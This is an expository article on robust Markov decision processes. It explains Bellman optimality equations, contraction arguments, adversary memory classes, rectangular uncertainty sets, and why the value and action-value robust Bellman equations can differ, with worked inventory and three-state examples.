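# Robust Bellman equations for values and Q-functions, and their use in reinforcement learning

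## Decision processes, Bellman equations and the worst-case problem

A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of repeated decisions with random outcomes. At each step, a controller observes the state of a system, picks an action and collects a reward, and the system then moves at random to a new state. The robust version adds an imagined adversary, who picks the probabilities of these moves from a given set to make the controller's reward as small as possible. Robust Bellman equations express the value of a state in this version in terms of the values of the states that may follow it, as Richard Bellman's equations from the 1950s do for the ordinary model. Much of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn to act from experience, is based on Bellman's original equations.

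### Values and action-values

An ordinary Markov decision process has $S$ states, $A$ actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor. The transition probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the chance that the system moves to state $s'$ when the controller takes action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. The reward $r(s,a)$ lies between 0 and 1. With a discount factor $\gamma\in[0,1)$, a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as the same reward today. Total discounted reward is therefore at most $1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$. This bound is also called the effective horizon, because it is roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter. At $\gamma=0.99$ it is 100 steps.

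A policy $\pi$ is the controller's rule for choosing actions. In full generality it may consult everything seen so far and may toss coins; a stationary policy looks only at the current state and never changes. The value of a policy in state $s$ is the expected discounted reward from there on,

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a_0)+\gamma\,r(s_1,a_1)+\gamma^{2}\,r(s_2,a_2)+\dots\big],$$

and its action-value, or Q-function, $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the same expectation when the controller takes action $a$ first and follows $\pi$ afterwards. Write $V^*$ and $Q^*$ for the highest values that any policy attains. They obey the Bellman optimality equations:

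$$V^*(s)=\max_{a}\Big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^*(s')\Big\},$$

$$Q^*(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a').$$

Since $V^*(s)=\max_a Q^*(s,a)$, either function can be computed from the other when $P$ is known. When $P$ is unknown, $Q^*$ is more useful, because a controller can choose a good action by comparing $A$ numbers, whereas with $V^*$ it also needs the transition probabilities to work out where each action leads.

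*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives a small example. From a start state $s_0$ the system moves either to a good state, with reward 1, or to a bad state, with reward 0, and from both it returns to $s_0$. Action $a_1$ leads to the good state with probability $p$ and action $a_2$ with probability $1-p$. Solving the Bellman equation gives $V^*(s_0)=\gamma\max(p,1-p)/(1-\gamma^2)$. With $p=0.9$ and $\gamma=0.9$ this is about 4.26, which is also the action-value of $a_1$. The action-value of $a_2$, which assumes optimal choices after the first action, is about 3.54.

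### Contractions, and the two things one has to prove

The right-hand side of either Bellman equation is an operator: it takes in any guess at the values and returns a new guess. Call it $T$. The optimal values are a fixed point of $T$, a guess that comes back unchanged. Whether there is only one such guess, and how to find it, depends on a property that recurs throughout the subject. An operator $F$ is a contraction with factor $\lambda<1$ if, for every two inputs $u$ and $v$,

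$$\|F(u)-F(v)\|_\infty\le\lambda\,\|u-v\|_\infty,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest entry in absolute value. Banach's fixed-point theorem then states that $F$ has exactly one fixed point $v^*$, and that repeated application finds it from any start $v_0$:

$$\|F^{k}(v_0)-v^*\|_\infty\le\lambda^{k}\,\|v_0-v^*\|_\infty .$$

The Bellman operator is a contraction with factor $\gamma$. If two guesses differ by at most $d$ in every entry, taking maxima over actions and averages over next states keeps the difference at most $d$. The operator also discounts by $\gamma$, so its outputs differ by at most $\gamma d$.

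Value iteration turns this theorem into an algorithm by applying $T$ repeatedly to any initial guess $Q_0$. Each round multiplies the error by at most $\gamma$, so *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) bounds the number of rounds needed for accuracy $\varepsilon$ by $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\log(\|Q_0-Q^*\|_\infty/\varepsilon)$. With $\gamma=0.99$, a start at zero and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this is about 690 rounds at most, regardless of the number of states, although each round takes more computation when there are more states. Grand-Clément notes a stopping rule that doesn't require knowing the solution. If one more application of $T$ changes no entry by more than $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)$, the current guess is within $\varepsilon$ of the solution.

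The theorem gives the Bellman equation a unique solution, but it remains to prove that this solution equals the best total reward over all policies, including those with a memory. For the ordinary problem the proof is short. Let $v^*$ be the fixed point and take any policy. Suppose the controller follows it for one step from state $s$ and then stops, receiving a final reward of $v^*(s')$ for the state $s'$ it has reached. Its expected total is at most the maximum over actions of the immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of $v^*(s')$, and by the Bellman equation that maximum is $v^*(s)$. By induction, the same bound holds if the controller stops after $H+1$ steps. The final reward then has weight $\gamma^{H+1}$, which tends to zero as $H$ grows, so no policy beats $v^*$. A policy that picks a maximising action in every state attains $v^*$, and that policy is stationary and needs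 no randomness.

This argument assumes that the transition probabilities in each state are known and do not depend on the past, so memory does not help the controller. Remembering the past can become useful when an adversary picks the probabilities.

Q-learning, which dates from Watkins's work of 1989, seeks the same fixed point without knowing $P$. Whenever the learner sees the system move from $s$ to $s'$ under action $a$, it shifts its estimate a little towards what that one observation suggests:

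$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\eta)\,Q(s,a)+\eta\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big],$$

where the step size $\eta$ lies between 0 and 1. The bracket is a noisy reading of the right-hand side of the Bellman equation for $Q$, and an unbiased one, because the expectation over next states stands outside the maximum. In the equation for $V$ the maximum stands outside the expectation, so a single sampled next state would not do. This is the practical reason why model-free methods learn action-values.

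### Why plan for the worst case

Everything so far assumes that the controller will face the same transition probabilities it planned or trained with, but often it will not. A simulator may leave out friction, or customers' habits may change after the data were collected. Wang, Si and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, add that the real system may depend on hidden variables that the simulator omits and the controller cannot observe, in which case the system's behaviour will not look Markov. Grand-Clément starts from another case, in which the model's probabilities are estimated from a finite record of past transitions and so are subject to error. The value of a policy depends on the transition probabilities through a matrix inverse, so it is hard to tell whether a policy that does well under the estimated probabilities also does well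 under slightly different ones.

How much caution to build in depends partly on which reason applies, because error from a finite record shrinks as the record grows, while running the simulator longer does not change the gap between it and the world.

Small errors in transition probabilities can greatly change a policy's value over a long horizon. A machine that yields a reward of 1 at every step while it runs has a value of 100 at $\gamma=0.99$ if it never breaks. If it breaks permanently with probability 0.01 per step, its value is $1/(1-0.99\times0.99)$, or about 50. An error of one percentage point in the probability of breaking therefore halves the policy's value, because the error applies at each of a hundred or so steps.

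The robust approach makes the possible errors explicit. The nominal model $P^0$ is the set of transition probabilities of the training environment. Around it one draws an uncertainty set, which holds all the transition probabilities one wants to guard against. A common choice admits, for each state and action, every distribution over next states that lies within a distance $\sigma$ of the nominal one:

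$$\big\{P(\cdot\mid s,a):\ \rho\big(P(\cdot\mid s,a),P^0(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\le\sigma\big\}.$$

Here $\rho$ measures how far apart two distributions are, and $\sigma$ is the radius of the set. One choice of $\rho$ is total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. With total variation and $\sigma=0.01$, the set around the machine that never breaks includes the one that breaks once in a hundred steps.

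The controller then looks for the policy with the best guarantee. In the notation of Wang and colleagues, with light changes, the problem is

$$\sup_{\pi\in\Pi}\ \inf_{\kappa\in\mathcal{K}}\ \mathbb{E}^{\pi,\kappa}_{\mu}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}r(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of the starting state, $\Pi$ is the class of policies open to the controller, and $\kappa$ is the adversary's rule for picking transition probabilities out of the uncertainty set, itself drawn from a class $\mathcal{K}$. (A supremum is a maximum that one may only be able to approach; an infimum is the same for a minimum.) The order of the two operations matters. The controller commits to a policy first, and the adversary replies in full knowledge of it. The problem goes back to Satia and Lave, who in 1973 studied decision processes with uncertain transition probabilities.

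The adversary is used to state a guarantee and does not imply that the world is hostile. A policy that earns at least 50 against the worst member of the set earns at least 50 against every other member too. How useful this guarantee is depends on the set. Wang and colleagues explain that too weak an adversary leaves out changes the controller will meet, while too strong an adversary makes the controller give up reward in the conditions that do occur to prepare for events that will not. The choice of $\sigma$ is a judgement about the application, which no theorem about Bellman equations settles.

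### How the data arrive

When the uncertainty set is known, the worst-case problem is computational. In reinforcement learning, the nominal model is usually unknown, and the learner has only samples from it. The learner can use these samples in broadly two ways. A model-based method first estimates the transition probabilities, typically by counting how often each next state followed each state and action, and then plans as if the estimate were true. A model-free method, such as Q-learning, updates its values directly from the samples without estimating the model. This can take much less memory. With 10,000 states and 10 actions, a full table of transition probabilities has a billion entries, while a Q-function has 100,000.

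Memory has a price in data. The usual yardstick is sample complexity, the number of sampled transitions a method needs in order to come within $\varepsilon$ of the right answer with high probability. For ordinary decision processes, Chen and colleagues give the figures, up to logarithmic factors, as

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}\ \text{ for the model-based method,}\qquad \frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2}\ \text{ for plain Q-learning.}$$

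At $\gamma=0.99$ the second is a hundred times the first. Q-learning with the usual step sizes does need the extra factor on a process with four states and two actions, so better analysis will not close the gap. A common explanation is that the maximum over noisy estimates tends to be too high, and the update feeds that excess back into the estimates.

Those figures assume that samples come from a generative model, the most convenient source. This is a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action the learner chooses, so every pair can receive the same number of samples. A learner in a running system instead has a single trajectory of states and actions, and it cannot jump to a state it wants to sample. If a fixed policy generates the trajectory, the state-action pair that comes up least often determines how many samples are needed. Chen and colleagues show that for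 Q-learning $1/\mu_{\min}$ replaces the factor $SA$, where $\mu_{\min}$ is the long-run share of time spent on that rarest pair, and that extra samples are needed until the starting point no longer affects the trajectory's distribution. If the learner picks the actions itself, it has to balance trying unfamiliar ones against collecting reward. The third source is a fixed dataset recorded by someone else, such as hospital records or driving logs. The learner cannot request more data, and it learns nothing about actions missing from the dataset.

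In the robust problem, the samples come from the nominal model in all three cases, but a policy's score is its worst-case performance over the whole uncertainty set. The learner must therefore evaluate its policy under transition probabilities it has never sampled from.

### One step at a time?

The max-min problem is hard to solve directly because the supremum runs over policies that may depend on the entire past, and the infimum over everything the adversary might do over an infinite horizon. A Bellman equation would instead look one step ahead. The value of a state would be the best achievable worst case of present reward plus discounted next value, with the adversary's choice confined to that step. If its solution is the value of the original problem, value iteration and Q-learning have natural robust counterparts. Otherwise, an algorithm based on the equation can converge to the wrong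 value.

This can happen even in the three-state example. Suppose the controller knows only that $p$ is either 0 or 1, and the adversary must choose one value and keep it. Grand-Clément shows that the best stationary policy tosses a fair coin at every visit to $s_0$, which at $\gamma=0.9$ guarantees about 2.37. The one-step equation has the same solution. But a controller with memory can toss the coin once, see which state it lands in, infer $p$, and reach the good state on every later visit, which guarantees about 4.29. The two numbers differ because a controller with memory can learn what the adversary chose, and the one-step equation does not account for this. Whether a one-step equation can replace the infinite-horizon problem therefore depends on what the controller and the adversary are allowed to do.

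## What the adversary knows and what it may change

An adversary is defined by how much of the past its choices may depend on and by which combinations of transition probabilities the uncertainty set contains. Both mattered in the three-state example, where the adversary had to keep a single value of $p$ and use it for both actions.

### Three grades of memory

At time $t$ the controller has seen the history $h_t=(s_0,a_0,\dots,s_{t-1},a_{t-1},s_t)$ and draws an action $a_t$ from $\pi_t(\cdot\mid h_t)$. The adversary also sees this action, so its history is $g_t=(h_t,a_t)$, and its rule $\kappa_t(\cdot\mid g_t)$ gives the distribution of the next state. Wang and colleagues classify both players by how much of these histories their rules use.

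| | Controller | Adversary |
|---|---|---|
| History-dependent | $\pi_t(\cdot\mid h_t)$ | $\kappa_t(\cdot\mid g_t)$ |
| Markov | $\pi_t(\cdot\mid s_t)$ | $\kappa_t(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t)$ |
| Static | $\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)$ | $\kappa(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t)$ |

A history-dependent player may use everything that has happened so far. A Markov controller uses only the time and the current state, while a Markov adversary also uses the current action. A static player uses the same information as a Markov player, except the time. A static controller therefore follows a stationary policy, and a static adversary chooses one table of transition probabilities before the start and never changes it. We write $\Pi_H,\Pi_M,\Pi_S$ for the three classes of controller and $\mathcal K_H,\mathcal K_M,\mathcal K_S$ for the three classes of adversary.

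The adversary knows the controller's whole policy, including the probabilities of any random choices, regardless of how much memory the adversary has. Its memory determines what it can recall of events during a run, such as the outcomes of those choices.

In a shop with uncertain demand, a static adversary picks one demand distribution, unknown to the shop, and uses it every day. A Markov adversary may pick a new distribution each day, so the shop can't rely on yesterday's sales to predict today's.

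In the three-state example, let $s_0$ be the state in which the shop decides which of two goods to stock, and let $p$, which is either 0 or 1, be the probability that customers want the first. If demand never changes, the shop can learn $p$ and secure the 4.29 found earlier for $\gamma=0.9$. If the adversary may change $p$ at every visit to $s_0$, Grand-Clément shows that the shop can do no better than the repeated coin toss, worth 2.37. A Markov adversary is enough to impose this limit. It knows the policy and its own earlier choices, so for each visit it can compute the probability that the shop stocks the first good, averaged over all possible histories. If that probability is above one half, it sets $p=0$, and otherwise $p=1$. The shop then stocks the right good with probability at most one half at each visit, however it uses its records.

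### Which probabilities can vary separately

Think of the transition probabilities as a table with one row, $P(\cdot\mid s,a)$, for each pair of state and action. An uncertainty set $\mathcal P$ is a collection of such tables. In a general set, the choice of one row may restrict the choice of any other. Rectangular sets rule out some of these links:

$$\text{S-rectangular: } \mathcal P=\prod_{s}\mathcal P_s,\qquad \text{SA-rectangular: } \mathcal P=\prod_{s,a}\mathcal P_{s,a}.$$

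Each element of $\mathcal P_s$ is a block of $A$ rows, one for each action in state $s$. Under S-rectangularity, the adversary chooses each state's block independently of the other states, but the rows within a block may depend on each other. Each element of $\mathcal P_{s,a}$ is a single row, and under SA-rectangularity the adversary chooses every row independently. An SA-rectangular set is therefore also S-rectangular, where $\mathcal P_s$ contains every block formed by taking one row from $\mathcal P_{s,a}$ for each action $a$.

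If each row may lie anywhere within distance $\sigma$ of its nominal row, the set is SA-rectangular. If the limit applies to the total distance over all actions in a state, the set is S-rectangular, because a large change to one row leaves less room for changes to the state's other rows. If a single limit applies to the total distance over the whole table, the set is general.

The set in the three-state example is S-rectangular, since only the transitions out of $s_0$ are uncertain. It is not SA-rectangular, because one number $p$ fixes the rows of both actions. The smallest SA-rectangular set that contains it also includes the table in which both actions lead to the bad state. Under that table the controller earns nothing, so the guarantee drops from 2.37 to 0.

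Wang and colleagues make the same point with an inventory. If $I_t$ is today's stock, $a_t$ the amount ordered and $D_t$ the demand, written as a positive number, tomorrow's stock is

$$I_{t+1}=\max(I_t+a_t-D_t,\,0).$$

A natural assumption is that the demand distribution may vary with the stock but not with the order the shop has just placed. This assumption gives an S-rectangular set. An SA-rectangular adversary could choose a different distribution for every order, with low demand when the order is large and high demand when it is small.

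Suppose a shop with empty shelves can order ten units or none. Customers want ten units with probability $q$ and none otherwise, and each unit left over or missing costs 1. The shop knows only that $q$ lies between 0.3 and 0.7. An SA-rectangular adversary chooses $q=0.3$ if the shop orders and $q=0.7$ if it doesn't, so the expected cost is 7 whatever the shop does. An S-rectangular adversary must use the same $q$ in both cases, so a shop that decides by a fair coin toss has an expected cost of 5 for every $q$. The SA-rectangular cost is 2 higher only because that model lets demand depend on the shop's order, which customers cannot see.

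Even the S-rectangular set gives the adversary more freedom than this example justifies, because it allows a different demand distribution at each stock level. If customers cannot see the shelves either, the distribution should be the same at all levels, which requires a general set. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) gives the reason for accepting the extra freedom. Without assumptions on the set, even approximating the worst-case value of a single fixed policy is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known or expected.

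### Whether the adversary sees the action

Rectangularity can also be interpreted in terms of when the adversary chooses. An SA-rectangular adversary can choose one row after seeing the state and the action. An S-rectangular adversary sees the state but must choose the rows for all actions before it sees the controller's action. With a general set, the adversary must choose the whole table before it sees the state.

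Seeing the action before choosing helps the adversary only when the rows depend on each other. If they don't, it can choose the worst row for each action in advance and lose nothing. If they do, and it must choose before seeing the action, it has to find a compromise that hurts the controller on average over the actions the controller might take. Grand-Clément describes the SA-rectangular problem as a game in which the players take turns, as in chess, and the S-rectangular problem as one in which they move at the same time, as in rock-paper-scissors. A predictable player can do badly when both move at the same time, which is why the shop tossed a coin.

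*Statistical Learning of Distributionally Robust Stochastic Control in Continuous State Spaces* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2024) makes this distinction in a model with a known law of motion, $X_{t+1}=f(X_t,A_t,W_t)$, where $X_t$ is the state, $A_t$ the action and $W_t$ random noise. The adversary can change only the distribution of the noise. A current-action-aware adversary may let that distribution depend on $A_t$, while a current-action-unaware adversary must use the same distribution for every action available at that moment, although it may still react to the past.

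One inequality shows why awareness makes the adversary stronger. Suppose there are finitely many actions and the controller takes action $a$ with probability $\phi(a)$. Let $m_a(\psi)$ be the expected present reward plus discounted next value when the action is $a$ and the noise has distribution $\psi$. Then

$$\sum_a\phi(a)\,\inf_{\psi}m_a(\psi)\ \le\ \inf_{\psi}\sum_a\phi(a)\,m_a(\psi).$$

The aware adversary on the left picks a separate $\psi$ for each action, while the unaware adversary on the right picks one $\psi$ for all actions, which the aware adversary could also do. For the shop that tosses a coin, the left side is $-7$ and the right side is $-5$.

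The continuous-state paper by Wang and colleagues gives an application for each kind of adversary. An aware adversary is reasonable for an investor who rebalances a portfolio, because returns may respond to the trades, and it suits highly competitive settings more generally. An unaware adversary suits a factory that produces to order, where the manager chooses how fast to work on the current job and the noise is the time until the next order. An aware adversary would make orders arrive close together exactly when the manager had chosen to work slowly. Real customers do not know the machine's speed, so a policy prepared for such arrivals would perform worse in normal operation. The unaware model avoids this, but it can be harder to learn and optimise.

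### How the values compare

Write $v(\Pi,\mathcal K)$ for the max-min value when the controller's policy comes from the class $\Pi$ and the adversary's rule from $\mathcal K$. A static rule is a special case of a Markov rule, which is a special case of a history-dependent one:

$$\Pi_S\subset\Pi_M\subset\Pi_H,\qquad \mathcal K_S\subset\mathcal K_M\subset\mathcal K_H.$$

Fix any policy $\pi$. An adversary with a larger class can still use every rule in the smaller class and may have a more damaging one besides, so the infimum over $\mathcal K_H$ is at most the infimum over $\mathcal K_M$, which is at most the infimum over $\mathcal K_S$. Since this is true of every policy, it stays true after taking the supremum over policies. More memory for the controller enlarges the set over which the supremum runs, and so works in the opposite direction:

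$$v(\Pi,\mathcal K_H)\le v(\Pi,\mathcal K_M)\le v(\Pi,\mathcal K_S),\qquad v(\Pi_S,\mathcal K)\le v(\Pi_M,\mathcal K)\le v(\Pi_H,\mathcal K).$$

The same reasoning orders the uncertainty sets if they come from a common source. Freely combining the blocks that occur in a general set, one for each state, gives an S-rectangular set that contains the general set. Freely combining single rows, one for each state-action pair, gives an SA-rectangular set that contains the S-rectangular one. For a given grade of memory, the SA-rectangular value is therefore the lowest and the general value the highest. This ordering need not hold for sets built separately. For example, an SA-rectangular set with a small radius may leave the controller better off than an S-rectangular set with a large one.

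These inequalities don't determine how large the gaps are. In the three-state example, eight of the nine pairings of controller and adversary have the same value, 2.37, because the controller can guarantee that much against any adversary by tossing a coin at every visit. The remaining pairing, a history-dependent controller against a static adversary, has value 4.29.

Markov and static adversaries can produce different worst-case rewards even when the controller has only one action. Grand-Clément describes a system with two states and a single action that gives a reward of 1 whenever the system stays where it is. The uncertainty set contains a transition table that sends both states to the first state, a table that sends both to the second, and all mixtures of the two. A Markov adversary can alternate between the two tables so that the system moves at every step and the reward is always 0.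 A static adversary has to keep one mixture, under which the system sometimes stays put. With $\gamma=0.9$ and a start in the first state, it cannot push the total discounted reward below about 4.99, because it cannot choose the two states' transitions separately. An S-rectangular set would let it send each state to the other and also reach 0.

### Matching the adversary to the application

The main objection to SA-rectangular sets is that they make policies too cautious. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* gives this as the reason for weaker assumptions, including S-rectangularity and r-rectangularity. Under r-rectangularity, a limited number of common factors determine all the transition probabilities. Neither of these two assumptions is a special case of the other, so they can't simply be ranked by caution.

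The inventory example supports the objection, but it also shows a limit to the S-rectangular remedy. A shop that always orders, or never does, faces an expected cost of 7 under either kind of set. A stationary policy that never randomises uses only one row in each state, so links between the rows of different actions do not restrain the adversary. The S-rectangular set gave a less cautious guarantee only because the shop could randomise. Wang and colleagues point out that in medicine, where a policy assigns treatments to patients, randomising may be neither legal nor ethical. If randomising is ruled out, replacing an SA-rectangular set with an S-rectangular one that permits the same rows does not improve the guarantee for a stationary policy.

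In other applications the freedom of an SA-rectangular adversary is realistic. Wang and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car at an intersection. Turning left, turning right and going straight on lead to different roads with different traffic, so an error in the model of one road need not imply an error in the models of the others. They also cite a driving algorithm by Ding and colleagues, based on an SA-rectangular set, that outperformed all the methods it was compared with. That set had a special structure, so the result is weak evidence for SA-rectangular sets in general. How realistic the adversary's freedom is depends on whether the errors for different actions have a common cause, as they do in the inventory example, where the cause is demand. There is no obvious common cause at the intersection.

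How much the adversary can remember is also an assumption about the real environment. Using a static adversary means assuming that the environment is a Markov decision process with the same states and actions as the model, and that only its fixed transition probabilities are unknown. This assumption suits probabilities estimated from records of a stable system. A Markov adversary also has no memory, but the transition probabilities may drift over time, as demand does from one day to the next.

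Planning against a history-dependent adversary can account for parts of the state that the controller cannot observe. Suppose a machine wears out with use, but the controller sees only whether it is running. The probability of a breakdown then depends on how hard the machine has worked in the past. The worst-case guarantee holds for the worn machine without a model of wear, but only if the breakdown probability stays inside the uncertainty set after every possible history.

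Other agents that learn can have the same effect as a hidden state. Wang and colleagues consider a program that learns to bid for online advertising in second-price auctions, where the winner pays the second-highest bid and bidding one's true value is safe. The program then moves to first-price auctions, where the winner pays its own bid and truthful bidding is no longer safe. Competitors there may adapt to the program's past bids, which would make the environment non-Markov given what the program observes. A full model of their learning could be too complex to specify or solve, so Wang and colleagues propose the history-dependent adversary as a workable approximation.

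Some published work mixes these assumptions. Wang and colleagues observe that many papers on robust reinforcement learning describe a static adversary but take their Bellman equations from Iyengar (2005), which mainly pairs a Markov adversary with a history-dependent controller. By the ordering above, the value against the Markov adversary is a lower bound on the value against the static one, though the bound may be loose, as in the three-state example. The two values are equal for SA-rectangular sets, which most of this literature uses.

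## The robust Bellman equations for values and for action-values

A robust Bellman equation includes both players' choices only at the current step and uses the value of the next state to account for everything that follows. It has one form for state values and another for action-values. The two forms agree for SA-rectangular sets but can have different solutions for S-rectangular sets, which matters because many learning algorithms rely on the action-value form.

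### The value equation

In state $s$ the controller picks a distribution $\phi$ over actions, and the adversary replies with a block of rows $p_s$ from that state's uncertainty set $\mathcal P_s$. If $V(s')$ is the amount the controller can secure from $s'$ onwards, the value of $s$ should be

$$V(s)=\sup_{\phi}\ \inf_{p_s\in\mathcal P_s}\ \sum_a\phi(a)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p_{s,a}(s')\,V(s')\Big].$$

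The infimum is inside the supremum because the adversary knows $\phi$ when it picks $p_s$. It picks the rows for all actions together, so its choice must satisfy any constraints that link them. If $\mathcal P_s$ contains only one block, the adversary has no choice, so the sum is linear in $\phi$ and a single action attains its maximum. The equation then reduces to the ordinary Bellman equation.

For a fixed stationary policy $\pi$ the supremum drops out:

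$$V^{\pi}(s)=\inf_{p_s\in\mathcal P_s}\ \sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p_{s,a}(s')\,V^{\pi}(s')\Big].$$

Grand-Clément interprets this second equation as the Bellman equation of an ordinary decision process in which the adversary is the decision maker. The states are the same, the adversary's actions in state $s$ are the blocks in $\mathcal P_s$, and its reward is the negative of the controller's expected reward. If $\mathcal P$ is S-rectangular, picking one block for each state amounts to picking a whole transition table from it. The theory of ordinary decision processes therefore applies, and $V^\pi$ is the true worst-case value of $\pi$. If $\mathcal P$ also includes its limit points, a single table is worst for every starting state.

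*Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (2026) cites the converse result that if the fixed-policy equation gives the true worst-case value for every policy, the problem is equivalent to one with an S-rectangular set. S-rectangularity is thus close to the weakest assumption under which one can evaluate policies one step at a time.

### Why there is exactly one solution

We write $\mathcal T$ for the operator on the right-hand side of the value equation. Like the ordinary Bellman operator, it is a contraction with factor $\gamma$. The proof has three steps.

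First, $\mathcal T$ is monotone, meaning that if $u(s')\le v(s')$ in every state, then $\mathcal Tu\le\mathcal Tv$ in every state. For any $\phi$ and $p_s$, the sum weights the next values by nonnegative probabilities, so it is no larger with $u$ than with $v$. Since this inequality holds for every $p_s$ and every $\phi$, it still holds after taking the infimum over $p_s$ and then the supremum over $\phi$.

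Adding a constant $c$ to every entry of $u$ adds $\gamma c$ to every entry of $\mathcal Tu$. The action probabilities sum to one, as do the next-state probabilities under every block, so the sum in the definition of $\mathcal Tu$ rises by $\gamma c$ whatever the players choose.

Now let $d=\|u-v\|_\infty$, the largest difference between two guesses. Then $u\le v+d$ in every state, and the two properties together give

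$$\mathcal Tu\ \le\ \mathcal T(v+d)\ =\ \mathcal Tv+\gamma d.$$

Exchanging $u$ and $v$ gives $\mathcal Tv\le\mathcal Tu+\gamma d$. Therefore $\mathcal Tu$ and $\mathcal Tv$ differ by at most $\gamma d$, and by Banach's theorem the equation has exactly one solution, which we call $V^*$. If rewards are between 0 and 1, $V^*$ is between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$. The same argument without the supremum proves these results for the fixed-policy equation. Value iteration converges at the same rate as in the ordinary problem, but each iteration must solve a small max-min problem in every state.

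The proof uses only that probabilities are non-negative and sum to one. It does not assume rectangularity or anything about the adversary's memory, so it cannot show that $V^*$ is the max-min value of the infinite-horizon problem. The robust Bellman equation has the solution $V^*$ even when $V^*$ is not that max-min value.

The system with two states and one action from the previous section, which earns 1 whenever it stays where it is, makes this concrete. With $p$ the probability that the next state is the first one, the one-step equation takes a separate infimum in each state:

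$$V(1)=\min_{p}\{p(1+\gamma V(1))+(1-p)\gamma V(2)\},\qquad V(2)=\min_{p}\{(1-p)(1+\gamma V(2))+p\,\gamma V(1)\}.$$

The solution is $V(1)=V(2)=0$, with $p=0$ in the first state and $p=1$ in the second. This matches the value found earlier against a Markov adversary. Against a static adversary, which must use the same $p$ in both states, the value was about 4.99 at $\gamma=0.9$. Both problems lead to the same equation, so its solution is correct only for the Markov adversary.

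For any S-rectangular set, $V^*$ is the best worst-case value that a stationary policy attains. Grand-Clément proves this from monotonicity. For any stationary policy $\pi$, $V^\pi\le\mathcal TV^\pi$, because $\mathcal T$ maximises over $\phi$ and $\pi$ may use a worse $\phi$. Applying $\mathcal T$ to both sides repeatedly gives a nondecreasing sequence that converges to $V^*$, so $V^\pi\le V^*$. A policy that uses a maximising $\phi$ in every state attains this bound, because $V^*$ solves its fixed-policy equation. Whether a controller with memory can do better depends on the adversary. In the three-state example with an unknown $p$, it can do better against a static adversary but not against a Markov one.

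### The action-value equation

The robust Bellman equation for action-values is

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\inf_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\ \sum_{s'}p(s')\,\max_{b}Q(s',b).$$

Here $\mathcal P_{s,a}$ is the set of possible rows for the pair $(s,a)$. If the uncertainty set is only S-rectangular, $\mathcal P_{s,a}$ contains each row that occurs for action $a$ in some block of $\mathcal P_s$. The right-hand side is again monotone, and adding a constant to $Q$ again adds $\gamma$ times that constant to the right-hand side, so this equation also has exactly one solution.

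The equation for $Q$ takes a separate infimum for each pair $(s,a)$, so the minimising rows for two actions in the same state may come from different blocks. Two S-rectangular sets with the same rows for each pair $(s,a)$ therefore give the same $Q$, even if they combine those rows into blocks differently. In effect, the equation replaces an S-rectangular set with the smallest SA-rectangular set that contains it.

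If the set is SA-rectangular to begin with, the replacement changes nothing, and the two equations agree. Write $m_a(p)$ for the present reward of action $a$ plus the discounted expected value of $V^*$ under the row $p$. Then

$$V^*(s)=\sup_\phi\inf_{p_s}\sum_a\phi(a)\,m_a(p_{s,a})=\sup_\phi\sum_a\phi(a)\inf_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}m_a(p)=\max_a\inf_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}m_a(p).$$

The second equality holds because each term contains a different row and the adversary may choose each row independently. The third holds because a weighted average never exceeds its largest term, and the controller can put all the weight on that term. If we call the last infimum $Q(s,a)$, then $V^*(s)=\max_aQ(s,a)$, and substituting this for the next state's value gives the action-value equation.

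The worst row for each action does not depend on $\phi$ here, and Grand-Clément uses this to show that the supremum and infimum can be swapped even if the SA-rectangular set is not convex. The worst rows still depend on $V^*$, so there may not be a single table that is the worst for every policy.

The relation $V^*(s)=\max_aQ(s,a)$ also holds for any S-rectangular set if the controller is not allowed to randomise. The supremum in the value equation then runs over single actions. When $\phi$ puts all its weight on $a$, the rows for other actions drop out of the sum, and the adversary picks the worst row in $\mathcal P_{s,a}$.

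When the uncertainty set is S-rectangular and the controller may randomise, only the inequality $\max_aQ(s,a)\le V^*(s)$ is guaranteed. Let $W(s)=\max_aQ(s,a)$. Then $W$ solves the value equation restricted to single actions. Allowing all distributions over actions can only raise the right-hand side, so $W\le\mathcal TW$. Applying $\mathcal T$ repeatedly gives $W\le V^*$, though $W$ can be much smaller than $V^*$.

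### Two solutions for one problem

Wang and colleagues use a variant of the three-state example in which the bad state $B$ has reward −1. The initial state $I$ has reward 0 and the good state $G$ has reward 1. The system always returns to $I$ from $G$ and $B$. In $I$, the controller has two actions, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and the adversary has two blocks. Under the first block, $a_1$ leads to $B$ and $a_2$ leads to $G$. The second block swaps these destinations.

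Let the controller take $a_1$ with probability $x$. The value equation gives $V(G)=1+\gamma V(I)$ and $V(B)=-1+\gamma V(I)$. The expected next value is therefore $\gamma V(I)+(1-2x)$ under the first block and $\gamma V(I)-(1-2x)$ under the second. The adversary takes the smaller of the two, so

$$V(I)=\gamma\max_{0\le x\le1}\big\{\gamma V(I)-|1-2x|\big\}.$$

The maximum is at $x=1/2$, where the controller flips a fair coin. This gives $V(I)=\gamma^2V(I)$, so $V(I)=0$. The controller then reaches $G$ and $B$ equally often under either block, and the rewards cancel on average.

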